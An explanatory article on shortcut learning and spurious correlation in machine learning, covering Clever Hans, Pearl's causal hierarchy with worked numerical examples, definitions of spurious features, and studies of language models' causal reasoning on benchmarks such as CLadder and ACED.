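# Cargo cult algorithms: learners that fit correlations but miss the structure behind the right answer

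## What a cargo cult algorithm is

A cargo cult algorithm is a program that learns from examples and predicts well for the wrong reason. It has learned something that accompanies the right answer, and it fails on questions that depend on what makes that answer right. Most research on this fault uses other names, chiefly "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation".

In a well-known case, researchers trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. It did well on further scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains that the program had learned to recognise almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the program could make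 a reasonable guess at the diagnosis from the hospital alone, having learned very little about pneumonia.

### The name

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) told a story about South Sea islanders who had watched aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted them to come back. The islanders laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and built a hut for a controller, who wore two pieces of wood as headphones and bamboo bars as antennas. Everything looked as it had before, but no aircraft landed. Feynman used the story to criticize research, much of it in psychology and education, that keeps the outward forms of science but, in his view, lacks the habit of reporting everything that might make its own results invalid.

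Anthropologists dispute the popular story. In *Cargo cults*, Lindstrom (2018) traces the term "cargo cult" to a disparaging 1945 piece in a colonial news magazine and reports that most anthropologists have abandoned it as misleading.

In *Cargo Cult AI* (2023), the physicist Edlyn Levine applied the metaphor to neural networks, programs that compute their output from a very large set of adjustable numbers. In Levine's account, the islanders mistook a correlation for a cause, because the war brought the planes and the landing strips only came along with it. Levine argued that neural networks are extremely good at finding correlations of this sort but cannot infer causes. The phrase has no settled technical meaning, however. The same essay also uses "cargo cult" for people who mistake a network's correlations for causes, and programmers have long applied the term to code.

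Research on cargo cult algorithms is published under other terms. Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common heading for failures that different groups had studied under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. "Spurious correlation" refers to the misleading link in the data. "Causal confusion" is common in work on programs that learn by imitating someone's actions and misidentify what caused them.

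### Learning from examples

A learner is a program that fits a rule to examples, and the fitted rule is the model. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the learner has to predict, such as "cow". A feature is any property of the input that a learner could use, such as colour, shape or wording. The training distribution is the process that produces the examples, such as particular photographers taking pictures in particular places during one season.

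The usual aim of training is the lowest average error on the examples. With *n* examples, inputs *x* and labels *y*, the learner looks for the rule *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The standard name for this is empirical risk minimisation, a term *Distribution inference risks* (2022) uses for ordinary correlation-based models. The formula has no term for why an answer is right, so the learner can use any feature that lowers the penalty. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses X-rays as an example. A model may reach 99% accuracy on a set of chest scans because hospital watermarks correlate with the diagnoses.

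Developers check a model on a test set, which consists of examples they set aside at random before training. The test examples therefore come from the same process as the training data. A good score is evidence that the rule works on new examples of the same kind, but not of how well it will work after a distribution shift, which is a change in the process that produces the examples, such as a move to another hospital.

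### Four conditions

A model is a cargo cult algorithm, in the sense used here, when four things are true of it:

1. In the training data a salient feature goes with the label. A salient feature is one that is easy to pick up, whether or not it bears on the question.
2. A different feature, the structural feature, determines the right answer to the question.
3. The model relies on the salient feature.
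4. The ordinary test data hide this reliance, because the two features still agree there.

A rule of this kind is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They grant that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", but specifying the question makes the choice somewhat less subjective. If the question is which animal a photograph shows, the animal's body is structural and the ground is not, though the ground may well be structural if the question is where the photograph was taken.

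Geirhos and colleagues showed how ordinary test data can hide a shortcut. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules work well on new pictures with the same layout, so scores on those pictures can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Most people would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it.

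### Cows and camels

The standard example in this literature is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a learner can keep its training error low by labeling green images as cows and beige images as camels. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned this into a numerical test problem in which the background values are a hundred times as large as the animal values, which makes the background more salient.

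A hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs is half cows and half camels. Of the 500 cows, 475 are on grass and 25 on sand. Of the 500 camels, 475 are on sand and 25 on grass. A rule that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right. It also scores about 95% on new photographs with the same mix.

If the backgrounds are swapped, every animal on grass now stands on sand and every animal on sand now stands on grass. The rule then labels 475 cows as camels and 475 camels as cows. It correctly labels only the 50 animals that were in the unusual place originally, so it scores 5%. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50% under either arrangement, so a score of 5% is a sign that the model has thoroughly learned to label the animals by the ground they stand on.

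The same arithmetic separates the fault from three others that people confuse with it.

| What the model does | Training photographs | New photographs, same mix | New photographs, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ground (shortcut) | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Recalls each training photograph, guesses on the rest (overfitting) | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Uses the animal correctly, but 5% of the labels are wrong (noise) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
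| Guesses throughout (ignorance) | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training examples that do not recur even in new examples of the same kind. The ordinary test set catches it, because the score falls from 100% on the training photographs to about 50% on the test photographs, even with the backgrounds unchanged. Ten times as many photographs from the same photographers would help against overfitting but do little about the shortcut, since 95% of the new cows would be standing on grass too.

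Noise is harder to distinguish from a shortcut by average accuracy alone, because both models in the table score 95% on ordinary test data. Wrong labels are scattered across all four groups of photographs, while the ground rule gets every typical photograph right and all 50 unusual ones wrong. A developer who scored the cows on sand separately would therefore find the fault without editing any pictures. This check would be impossible if every cow in the data stood on grass.

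Real classifiers also fail this way, though less cleanly. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one seaside photograph, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

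They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on other days at the same locations and 41% at nine new ones, though the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, so the surroundings matter a good deal, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Some background remains inside the box, and the camera, light and viewing angle also change with the location, so the experiment measures more than the effect of background. Researchers still use these photographs to test how classifiers handle a change of location. *WildIng* (2026), for example, reports accuracy at both familiar and unfamiliar locations.

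### Clever Hans

The model case of detecting such a learner long predates neural networks and involves a horse named Hans. His owner, Mr von Osten of Berlin, believed he had taught Hans to read, count and do sums. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and was right often enough to convince many serious observers. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests, begun in 1904, that settled whether Hans could do these things.

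Pfungst first tested Hans on questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. Someone showed Hans a card with a number that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result.

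The answers were evidently coming from the people. To find out how they reached Hans, Pfungst planned to block one sense after another, starting with sight. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which the horse certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which it could. Hans wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

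Smaller blinders, used in earlier attempts, had not reliably blocked Hans's view. In more than a third of those trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked over the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, and wrongly concluded that the horse did not need visual signs.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners made these movements unintentionally. Pfungst confirmed that Hans was responding to them by making the movements on purpose. He could get Hans to tap any number he chose, and Hans made errors when Pfungst held still.

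Hans meets all four conditions, although he was a horse and not a program. The questioner's head movement correlated with the right answer, but the number on the card determined it. Hans relied on the movement, and ordinary demonstrations could not expose this because the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

The first sense Pfungst blocked was the one that mattered, but an experimenter in Feynman's address had to control for several. He wanted rats in a long corridor of doors to learn to take the third door along from wherever they started. They kept returning to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors to look alike, then used chemicals to change the smell after each run, then covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the lights of the laboratory. The rats still found the old door, because they were going by the sound of the floor under their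 feet. He could stop this only by setting the corridor on sand. (Feynman named the experimenter as Young and gave the year as 1937. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces the work, with fair confidence, to Quin Curtis, who wrote theses at the University of Michigan in 1931 and 1936.) Feynman said that whenever the experimenter relaxed any one of these controls, the rats could tell the doors apart again.

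## Questions that correlations cannot answer

Watching Hans could not prove that the questioner's head movement made the horse stop, because a horse that could count would have stopped at the same number. Pfungst had to make the movement himself to find out. A learner with a fixed set of examples cannot run such an experiment, and some questions cannot be answered without an experiment or an assumption that takes the place of one.

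### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions into three kinds by what it takes to answer them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of each: what a symptom indicates about a disease, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

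A question about association is a question about how often Y is 1 among the cases where X happens to be 1, written $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$. It can be answered from a large enough table of past cases. Ordinary training on labelled examples is meant to produce answers of this kind.

A question about intervention is about how often Y would be 1 if someone set X to 1 from outside, written $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$. The "do" means that this person overrides whatever normally determines X and leaves every other process as it was.

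A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have turned out if X had been different. The expression $P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$ is the probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 1, in a case where both were actually 0.

Bareinboim and colleagues use dice to show how much seeing can differ from doing. Someone rolls two dice and reports their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

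### Two causal models with the same data

In Levine's version of the cargo cult story, the war brought both the planes and the landing strips. An example with invented numbers shows why data alone can fail to settle a causal question. Let X = 1 if an island has a landing strip, and Y = 1 if cargo arrives there. A survey of 1,000 islands finds 400 with both, 400 with neither, 100 with only a strip and 100 with only cargo. X and Y each equal 1 on half the islands, and they agree on 80% of them.

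At least two causal models fit the survey. (A causal model describes how each variable gets its value. It is a different thing from the model that a learner fits.)

In causal model A, half the islands happen to have a strip, and strips attract cargo. Cargo arrives on 80% of islands with a strip and 20% of islands without one.

In causal model B, the war reaches half the islands, and the survey doesn't record which. Every island the war reaches gets a strip, and no other island does. Cargo comes to 80% of the islands the war reaches and 20% of the rest, and the strips have no effect on whether it comes.

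Now suppose someone builds a strip on every island. In A, 80% of them get cargo. In B the building work has no effect on where the war goes, so the chance of cargo is the average over islands it reaches and islands it misses:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

| | A: strips bring cargo | B: war brings both |
|---|---|---|
| Islands with a strip | 50% | 50% |
| Cargo, among islands that have a strip | 80% | 80% |
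| Cargo, among islands that have none | 20% | 20% |
| Cargo, if someone builds a strip on every island | 80% | 50% |
| Cargo, if someone removes every strip | 20% | 50% |

Even a survey of a million islands would give the same figures in the first three rows for A and B, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. A learner trained on it would predict cargo from strips with 80% accuracy under either causal model. In B, that accuracy would fall once people began building strips to attract cargo. An experiment would distinguish the two models quickly. If people built strips on 100 randomly chosen islands, cargo would come to about 80 of them in A and about 50 in B.

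Experiments, in turn, leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose A is right, and an island has no strip and no cargo. Would cargo have come if there had been a strip? Perhaps 80% of islands get cargo exactly when they have a strip, and the other 20% exactly when they don't. This island must then be one of the 80%, so a strip would certainly have brought cargo. Or perhaps 60% of islands get cargo exactly when they have a strip, 20% always get it and 20% never do. The chance that a strip would have brought cargo is then 60 out of 80, or 75%. Both versions predict that in every experiment with strips, 80% of islands with a strip and 20% of islands without one will get cargo.

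### A correlation with the wrong sign

In the island example, the correlation exaggerates the effect of a strip. A correlation can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as in a worked example from Bareinboim and colleagues about a drug for a deadly disease.

A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease, but nobody records this. High blood pressure affects 95% of the resistant patients and none of the others. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

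In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks effective in the records because physicians give it mainly to the people it helps. The counterfactual figure is different again, since only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug.

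An analyst could still get the right answer from these records, given one extra piece of knowledge, namely that the physicians went by blood pressure and by nothing else connected with survival. The analyst would look at the treated patients separately at each blood pressure level Z, and weight the results by how common each level is in the whole population:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=1, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

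High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of patients, and all of those who are treated survive. Among the remaining 76.25%, about 1.6% of the treated survive. The weighted sum is 25%, the correct answer. But the records of treatment, blood pressure and survival cannot show that blood pressure was the only sign of resistance the physicians used. If they had also used an unrecorded sign, the same formula could have given a wrong answer.

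### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of observed variables, hidden background influences with a probability distribution, and a rule for each observed variable that computes its value from the background and from other variables. If one of these models is drawn at random, then with probability 1, knowing the answers to every question of one kind does not determine the answer to some question of the next kind.

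The theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The draw must come from a smooth distribution, meaning one that does not concentrate probability on special cases. The theorem also allows the rival causal models to have any rules and any hidden influences. It therefore applies to someone who has the data and knows nothing else about how they arose.

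Experiments can settle what would have happened in exceptional cases, such as when Y is always an exact copy of X. Observations alone never settle the result of every intervention, because whatever the true causal model is, another one produces the same observations and a different result for some intervention.

Even when a treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, the data may not show whether the treatment works. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case where the two look like unrelated coin flips, and two causal models fit the data. In one, the treatment does nothing. In the other, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the records don't show this benefit because the quarter of patients it would help are always among the untreated.

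Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not prove causal inference is impossible in general, since much of the field studies which assumptions make it possible. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, recall one such set of assumptions. If all the relationships are linear, the random noise does not follow a bell curve, and no two variables share a hidden cause, observation alone is enough to recover the whole causal model.

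Data may be unable to verify such assumptions. Ibeling and Icard proved that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify, in general, inferring counterfactuals from experiments. This holds even if the time order of all the variables is known.

### The argument that networks cannot answer "why"

Pearl argued that systems which learn only associations cannot reason about new actions or explain outcomes, however much data they have. Levine applied the same reasoning to neural networks, including language models, which are networks trained to predict text, such as those behind chat assistants. The argument has three premises:

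1. The network learns from observational data.
2. Observational data fit several causal models that disagree about what an action would do.
3. Nothing else in the network or its training supplies the assumptions that would pick out the right one.

If all three hold, the network has no basis for choosing between A and B, so any correct answer it gives about an action is luck.

Levine's example is a question the mathematician Mark Kac asked in 1966, "Can one hear the shape of a drum?" Job candidates often tell her that a network could learn to, given enough recordings. But in the 1990s mathematicians analysed the equation for a vibrating surface and proved that some drums of different shapes make exactly the same sound. Recordings alone would not have revealed this. A network trained on recordings of one such drum would give that drum's shape when it heard the other.

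The claim that observations don't fully determine causes is the most secure part of the argument, because the hierarchy theorem supports it. Whether the other two premises hold depends much more on the network.

The premise that the data are observational fits the pneumonia classifier well, because it received only scans and diagnoses, and nobody moved the metal token to see what would happen. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* extends the premise to nearly all current language models and concludes that any causal reasoning they seem to do must come from regularities in their training text.

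This confuses two senses of "observational". A language model does receive its training text passively, but much of that text describes experiments. Someone who reads a report of a drug trial learns the result of an intervention without intervening on anything. In the island example, a reader could rule out A by understanding and believing one sentence: "They built strips on a hundred islands picked by lot, and cargo came to half of them." The theorem still applies to the text, but the observed variables there are words, which can still carry information about what happens when people build strips.

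The premise is weaker still for language models that act, for instance by running code or changing a database. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) counts such an action as an intervention only if the agent sets X by its own decision, independently of whatever normally causes X. The results are then samples from the distribution under do(X), so the agent does not need to correct for hidden common causes. An agent that only rephrases a question to the same language model does not meet this condition.

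The remaining premise, that nothing else supplies the missing assumptions, can fail. Text often states them, as when a hospital's guidelines say who gets a drug, and a user can put them in the question. Lampinen and colleagues also showed in 2023 that a learner trained only passively can pick up a strategy of experimenting, then use it to gather the decisive evidence when it gets the chance to act. There is also a theorem that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

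So the argument holds for a classifier that sees only inputs and labels and has no helpful assumptions built in, but not for language models in general. This does not show that language models reason about causes. Zečević and colleagues (2023) replied in *Causal Parrots* that language models may talk about causes without being causal. According to Chang and Geng, the paper also gives formal arguments that training to predict the next word cannot implement the do operation. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer can repeat it, much as Hans could tap out the right number. Researchers cannot use familiar questions to tell recitation from reasoning, so they have turned to invented ones.

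### Formal problems and their surface patterns

The most widely used invented problems come from CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It picks a small causal diagram and some probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the correct answer. The questions cover all three kinds that Pearl distinguishes.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI, answered 55.5% correctly, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

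Their October 2026 study gives reason to doubt what that score means. Many questions about the effect of an action give the probability of the outcome without the action and then with it. Comparing the two numbers, and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, almost always gives the right answer. In another group, the answer depends only on whether the wording contains a "not". Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on surface features such as question length and the order of the numbers, and it scored 87%.

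The researchers then deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal diagram, which a formal derivation needs. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities instead, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but in almost none after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

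Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned patterns in how the program generates them. They infer this from the models' behaviour and have no direct evidence of what was in the training data. Deleting the diagram may also have had little effect because a competent reader, even one who had never seen the questions, could guess it from the remaining numbers and a familiar story.

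Results on a second set of problems, CounterBench, do not fit this explanation neatly. All the commercial models tested scored at chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%. But small models deliberately trained on CLadder questions scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have gained some of the same benefit. They may have been hurt by what the researchers call a one-word prompt, although allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to reason first raised its score only from 49.3% to 52.1%. The safest conclusion is that a high CLadder score, whatever produces it, is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

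### Answering the wrong kind of question

Chang and Geng looked for a more specific mistake, in which a model answers a question about an intervention as if it were a question about association. They call this rung collapse, because people often picture Pearl's three kinds of question as the rungs of a ladder. Each of their 1,360 scenarios describes a correlation that seems to support a causal claim but does not.

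GPT-3.5 Turbo made the mistake in 17.3% of the scenarios, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7.7% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. One reported figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 0.9%, but *CausalT5k* (2026), which describes the test set, gives 1.5%.

The rates are low, but the test is lenient, because the right answer in this set is always that the causal claim fails. A model that rejected every causal claim would score 100%. The rates also depend on the prompts. Meta's Llama 3.3 collapsed in 15.1% of scenarios at first, and in 3.8% when Chang and Geng reran a large part of the test with revised prompts.

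GPT-5.2 retried the roughly 50 scenarios it had got wrong. With feedback about the outcome alone, it reached the right answer in 24.5% of them. With a critique of its reasoning, such as one pointing out a common cause it had not considered, it did so in 77.6%. This figure probably overstates how well critiques work, because they also nudge the model towards rejecting the claim, and rejecting it was always correct here.

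Their theoretical point does not depend on these numbers. A model that mistakes a correlation for a cause will often give the right answer anyway, and training that rewards right answers then reinforces the mistake. In a situation like causal model B, rewards that depend only on X and Y can never correct the belief that X causes Y.

### Knowing when the data cannot decide

A learner given only the survey of islands should decline to say what building a strip would do. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether models recognise such cases. Each problem has an invented story, a table of data and a question, and the model writes code to analyse the data. For some questions, the only right answer is that the story and data don't provide enough information to tell.

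In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and both depend on the permeability of the subsoil, which nobody measures. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing how much farmers irrigate. Without further assumptions, an instrument is not enough to determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion over the whole population.

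Every model worked out the causal diagram from the stories almost perfectly, but the models differed in whether they could work out what it implied. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that the data were enough to determine an effect when the data were not. They usually made this error because the story contained an instrumental variable. Some models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

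OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best by a clear margin on the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, including those where it should decline. It passed 96.1% of them on an exam modelled on real data sets and 90.4% on a harder one. The weakest of the twelve models, Google's small Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2% and 47.4%. Astra's result is hard to explain by memorisation, since Leban and colleagues generate new problems and compute the answers. They also say that a program could generate new exams at will, but Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest that this protects better against models memorising questions than against models learning patterns in the program's questions.

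Open-ended counterfactuals remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on questions about the long-run consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The models did better on scientific and technical topics, where stable laws govern much of what would follow.

### Letting the model experiment

All of these tests give the model its evidence. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own experiments, as Pfungst chose his. In the main test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has dropped. The model can change any of about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so memorised facts are little help.

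A recommendation passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair. The model must also give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all open-weight models stayed below 4%.

Success depended heavily on the hidden causal structure. The table shows how often the repair itself worked for five of the nine structures.

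| Hidden structure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correlate of the outcome looks like its cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A control changes the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

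The figures for Astra and Sol come from only 18 attempts per structure, so 6% is a single success. Even so, the best models often succeeded where the correlation pointed the wrong way, which a system limited to associations could do only by luck.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues told the models which causal question to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49% when it guessed without data and 94% when it could gather observations and run interventions, though the two sets of tasks differed slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90% on this test but almost never repaired a system in the main test. GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern, scoring between 41% and 77% depending on how the researchers organised its work.

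Chen and colleagues also traced where each repair attempt went wrong. Most of the models with public weights tested a control that mattered by itself in fewer than half of the cases. The strongest models usually found the right controls but often missed the dose or the combination that worked. Models that found a working repair during their experiments almost always recommended it.

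## Which features count as structure

Experiments such as Pfungst's show what makes an outcome change. One could therefore define structural features as the causes of the right answer, and spurious features as any others correlated with it. Statisticians use "spurious" similarly, for a correlation between two variables that arises by chance or because a third variable causes both.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed this definition for images. In their example, someone looks at pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and sometimes reacts. The reaction rate is zero with neither bar, one third with only a vertical bar, two thirds with only a horizontal bar, and 100% with both, so both bars help to predict the reaction. But when an experimenter chooses which bars to draw, the rate is 83% with a horizontal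 bar and 17% without one, whether or not there is a vertical bar. The vertical bar is only a sign of something outside the picture that also influences the reaction. Chalupka and colleagues call the horizontal bar the visual cause and the vertical bar a spurious correlate.

The definition works well here, and it works for cows on grass. It does less well with a doctor's diagnosis.

### Diagnosis from symptoms

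Doctors usually recognise a disease by its effects. Suppose half of all adults do dusty work, and a lung disease affects 15% of them and 5% of everyone else, or 10% of adults overall. Of those who are ill, 90% have a cough, compared with 5% of the healthy. Dust is a cause of the disease but the cough is not, since making a healthy person cough would not make them ill.

The causal definition counts dust as structural and the cough as spurious, but for diagnosis these labels should be swapped. Even among people who do dusty work, 85% are healthy, so the most accurate rule based on dust alone is to call everyone healthy. That rule is right 90% of the time but detects none of the people who are ill. A rule based on the cough is right 94.5% of the time and detects 90% of them.

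Adding effects to the definition would not fix it, because effects can mislead too. Whether a cough is a good basis for the diagnosis depends on which other illnesses are common. In a winter when colds make 40% of healthy people cough, the accuracy of the cough rule falls to 63%.

### The hospital's mark

The pneumonia program relied on a metal token that showed which hospital a scan came from. The token is irrelevant to whether the lungs are diseased, because moving it to another scan would not change anyone's lungs.

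But suppose an insurer wants to predict which diagnosis the hospital will record. One hospital records pneumonia whenever a scan is doubtful, and another does so only when its doctors are sure. The same lungs can then get different diagnoses at the two hospitals, so the hospital helps determine the right answer, and the token is a good way to identify the hospital. Moving the token still wouldn't change the diagnosis, because it is a sign of the cause, as a cough is a sign of disease. When the labels come from hospital records, a learner is trained to predict what the hospital recorded, even if its developers want to know about the lungs.

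Chalupka and colleagues make a similar point about a barometer. The needle is only correlated with rain, since moving it does not change the weather, but its reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. Whether the needle counts as a cause therefore depends on which effect is in question.

Whether a feature counts as structure depends on the question being asked and on the range of circumstances in which the answer has to be right. Research definitions differ mainly in how they specify the question and the circumstances.

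### Causal, stable and invariant features

A causal parent of the label is a feature that directly causes it. If $X_{pa}$ stands for all the parents, then $P(Y \mid X_{pa})$ stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than the label. Defining structure as the causal parents is attractive because this relationship holds in a very wide range of circumstances, but the data must include all the parents.

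Another definition asks only for stability and does not mention causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, call a set of features $X_I$ invariant between two populations P and Q if

$$P(Y \mid X_I) = Q(Y \mid X_I)$$

Skin cancer is one example, with two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The first group of symptoms depends on skin tone, so its link with the disease changes between populations. If the second group's link with the disease stays the same, the causes and the second group of symptoms together form an invariant set, which may well predict the disease better than the causes alone.

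The lung disease example shows why the set should also include the causes. In the original population, 67% of people with a cough are ill. In a mining town where everyone does dusty work, the figure is 76%, so a cough alone is not a stable predictor. But among people who both cough and do dusty work, 76% are ill in either place.

Counterfactual invariance, a definition from 2021, is about edits to a single input. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

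$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if Z had been $z$. A cow classifier meets this condition for the background if swapping grass for sand never changes its answer. The definition is precise about what it means to ignore a feature, but someone still has to decide which features a model should ignore.

### Can a single word be structural?

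Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter standard for language. They argued that in a task that requires understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_i=1) = 0.5$$

for every word *i*, where $X_i = 1$ means that the word is present. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear after a "not" or in a sarcastic remark.

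Gardner and colleagues also modelled how such correlations get into data. Suppose the people who write the examples discard a negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r*. An example containing the word is then positive with probability $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds if *r* is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change this probability, but makes the correlation easier to detect.

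They found a very large number of these correlations in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Even words as ordinary as "for" and "there" were correlated with a label. They then showed a trained model single words on their own. The model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for words that were strongly correlated with that label in the data than for words that were not.

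Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the claim on a toy grammar. Each sentence names a food, says that it was or was not something, and ends with an adjective, as in "The pizza was not delicious". The label is whether the reviewer liked the food. A number α sets how strongly opinion favours pizza over sushi:

$$P(\text{pizza, liked}) = P(\text{sushi, disliked}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{4}$$

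$$P(\text{pizza, disliked}) = P(\text{sushi, liked}) = \frac{1-\alpha}{4}$$

β₊ and β₋ are the shares of positive and negative reviews, respectively, that don't contain "not". The table gives the results for α = 0.6, first when negation is rare and then when it appears in half of all reviews.

| Word in the review | Positive reviews, if β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | Positive reviews, if β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 | Does changing the word change the label? |
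|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | 80% | No |
| "delicious" | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| "not" | 50% | 50% | Yes |

"Pizza" is spurious in the ordinary sense. It predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the reviewer's opinion, and the correlation could fail in a town where people prefer sushi. "Delicious" also predicts the label when negation is rare, but it does so because of its meaning. Gardner and colleagues' standard treats these two correlations alike. When half of all reviews contain a negation, neither "delicious" nor "not" correlates with the label, although changing either word reverses the label.

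A word can therefore correlate with a label without being spurious in the causal sense. The correlation is also weak evidence of a problem, because perfect balance requires α = 0 and both β's at exactly one half, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a film review's verdict shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

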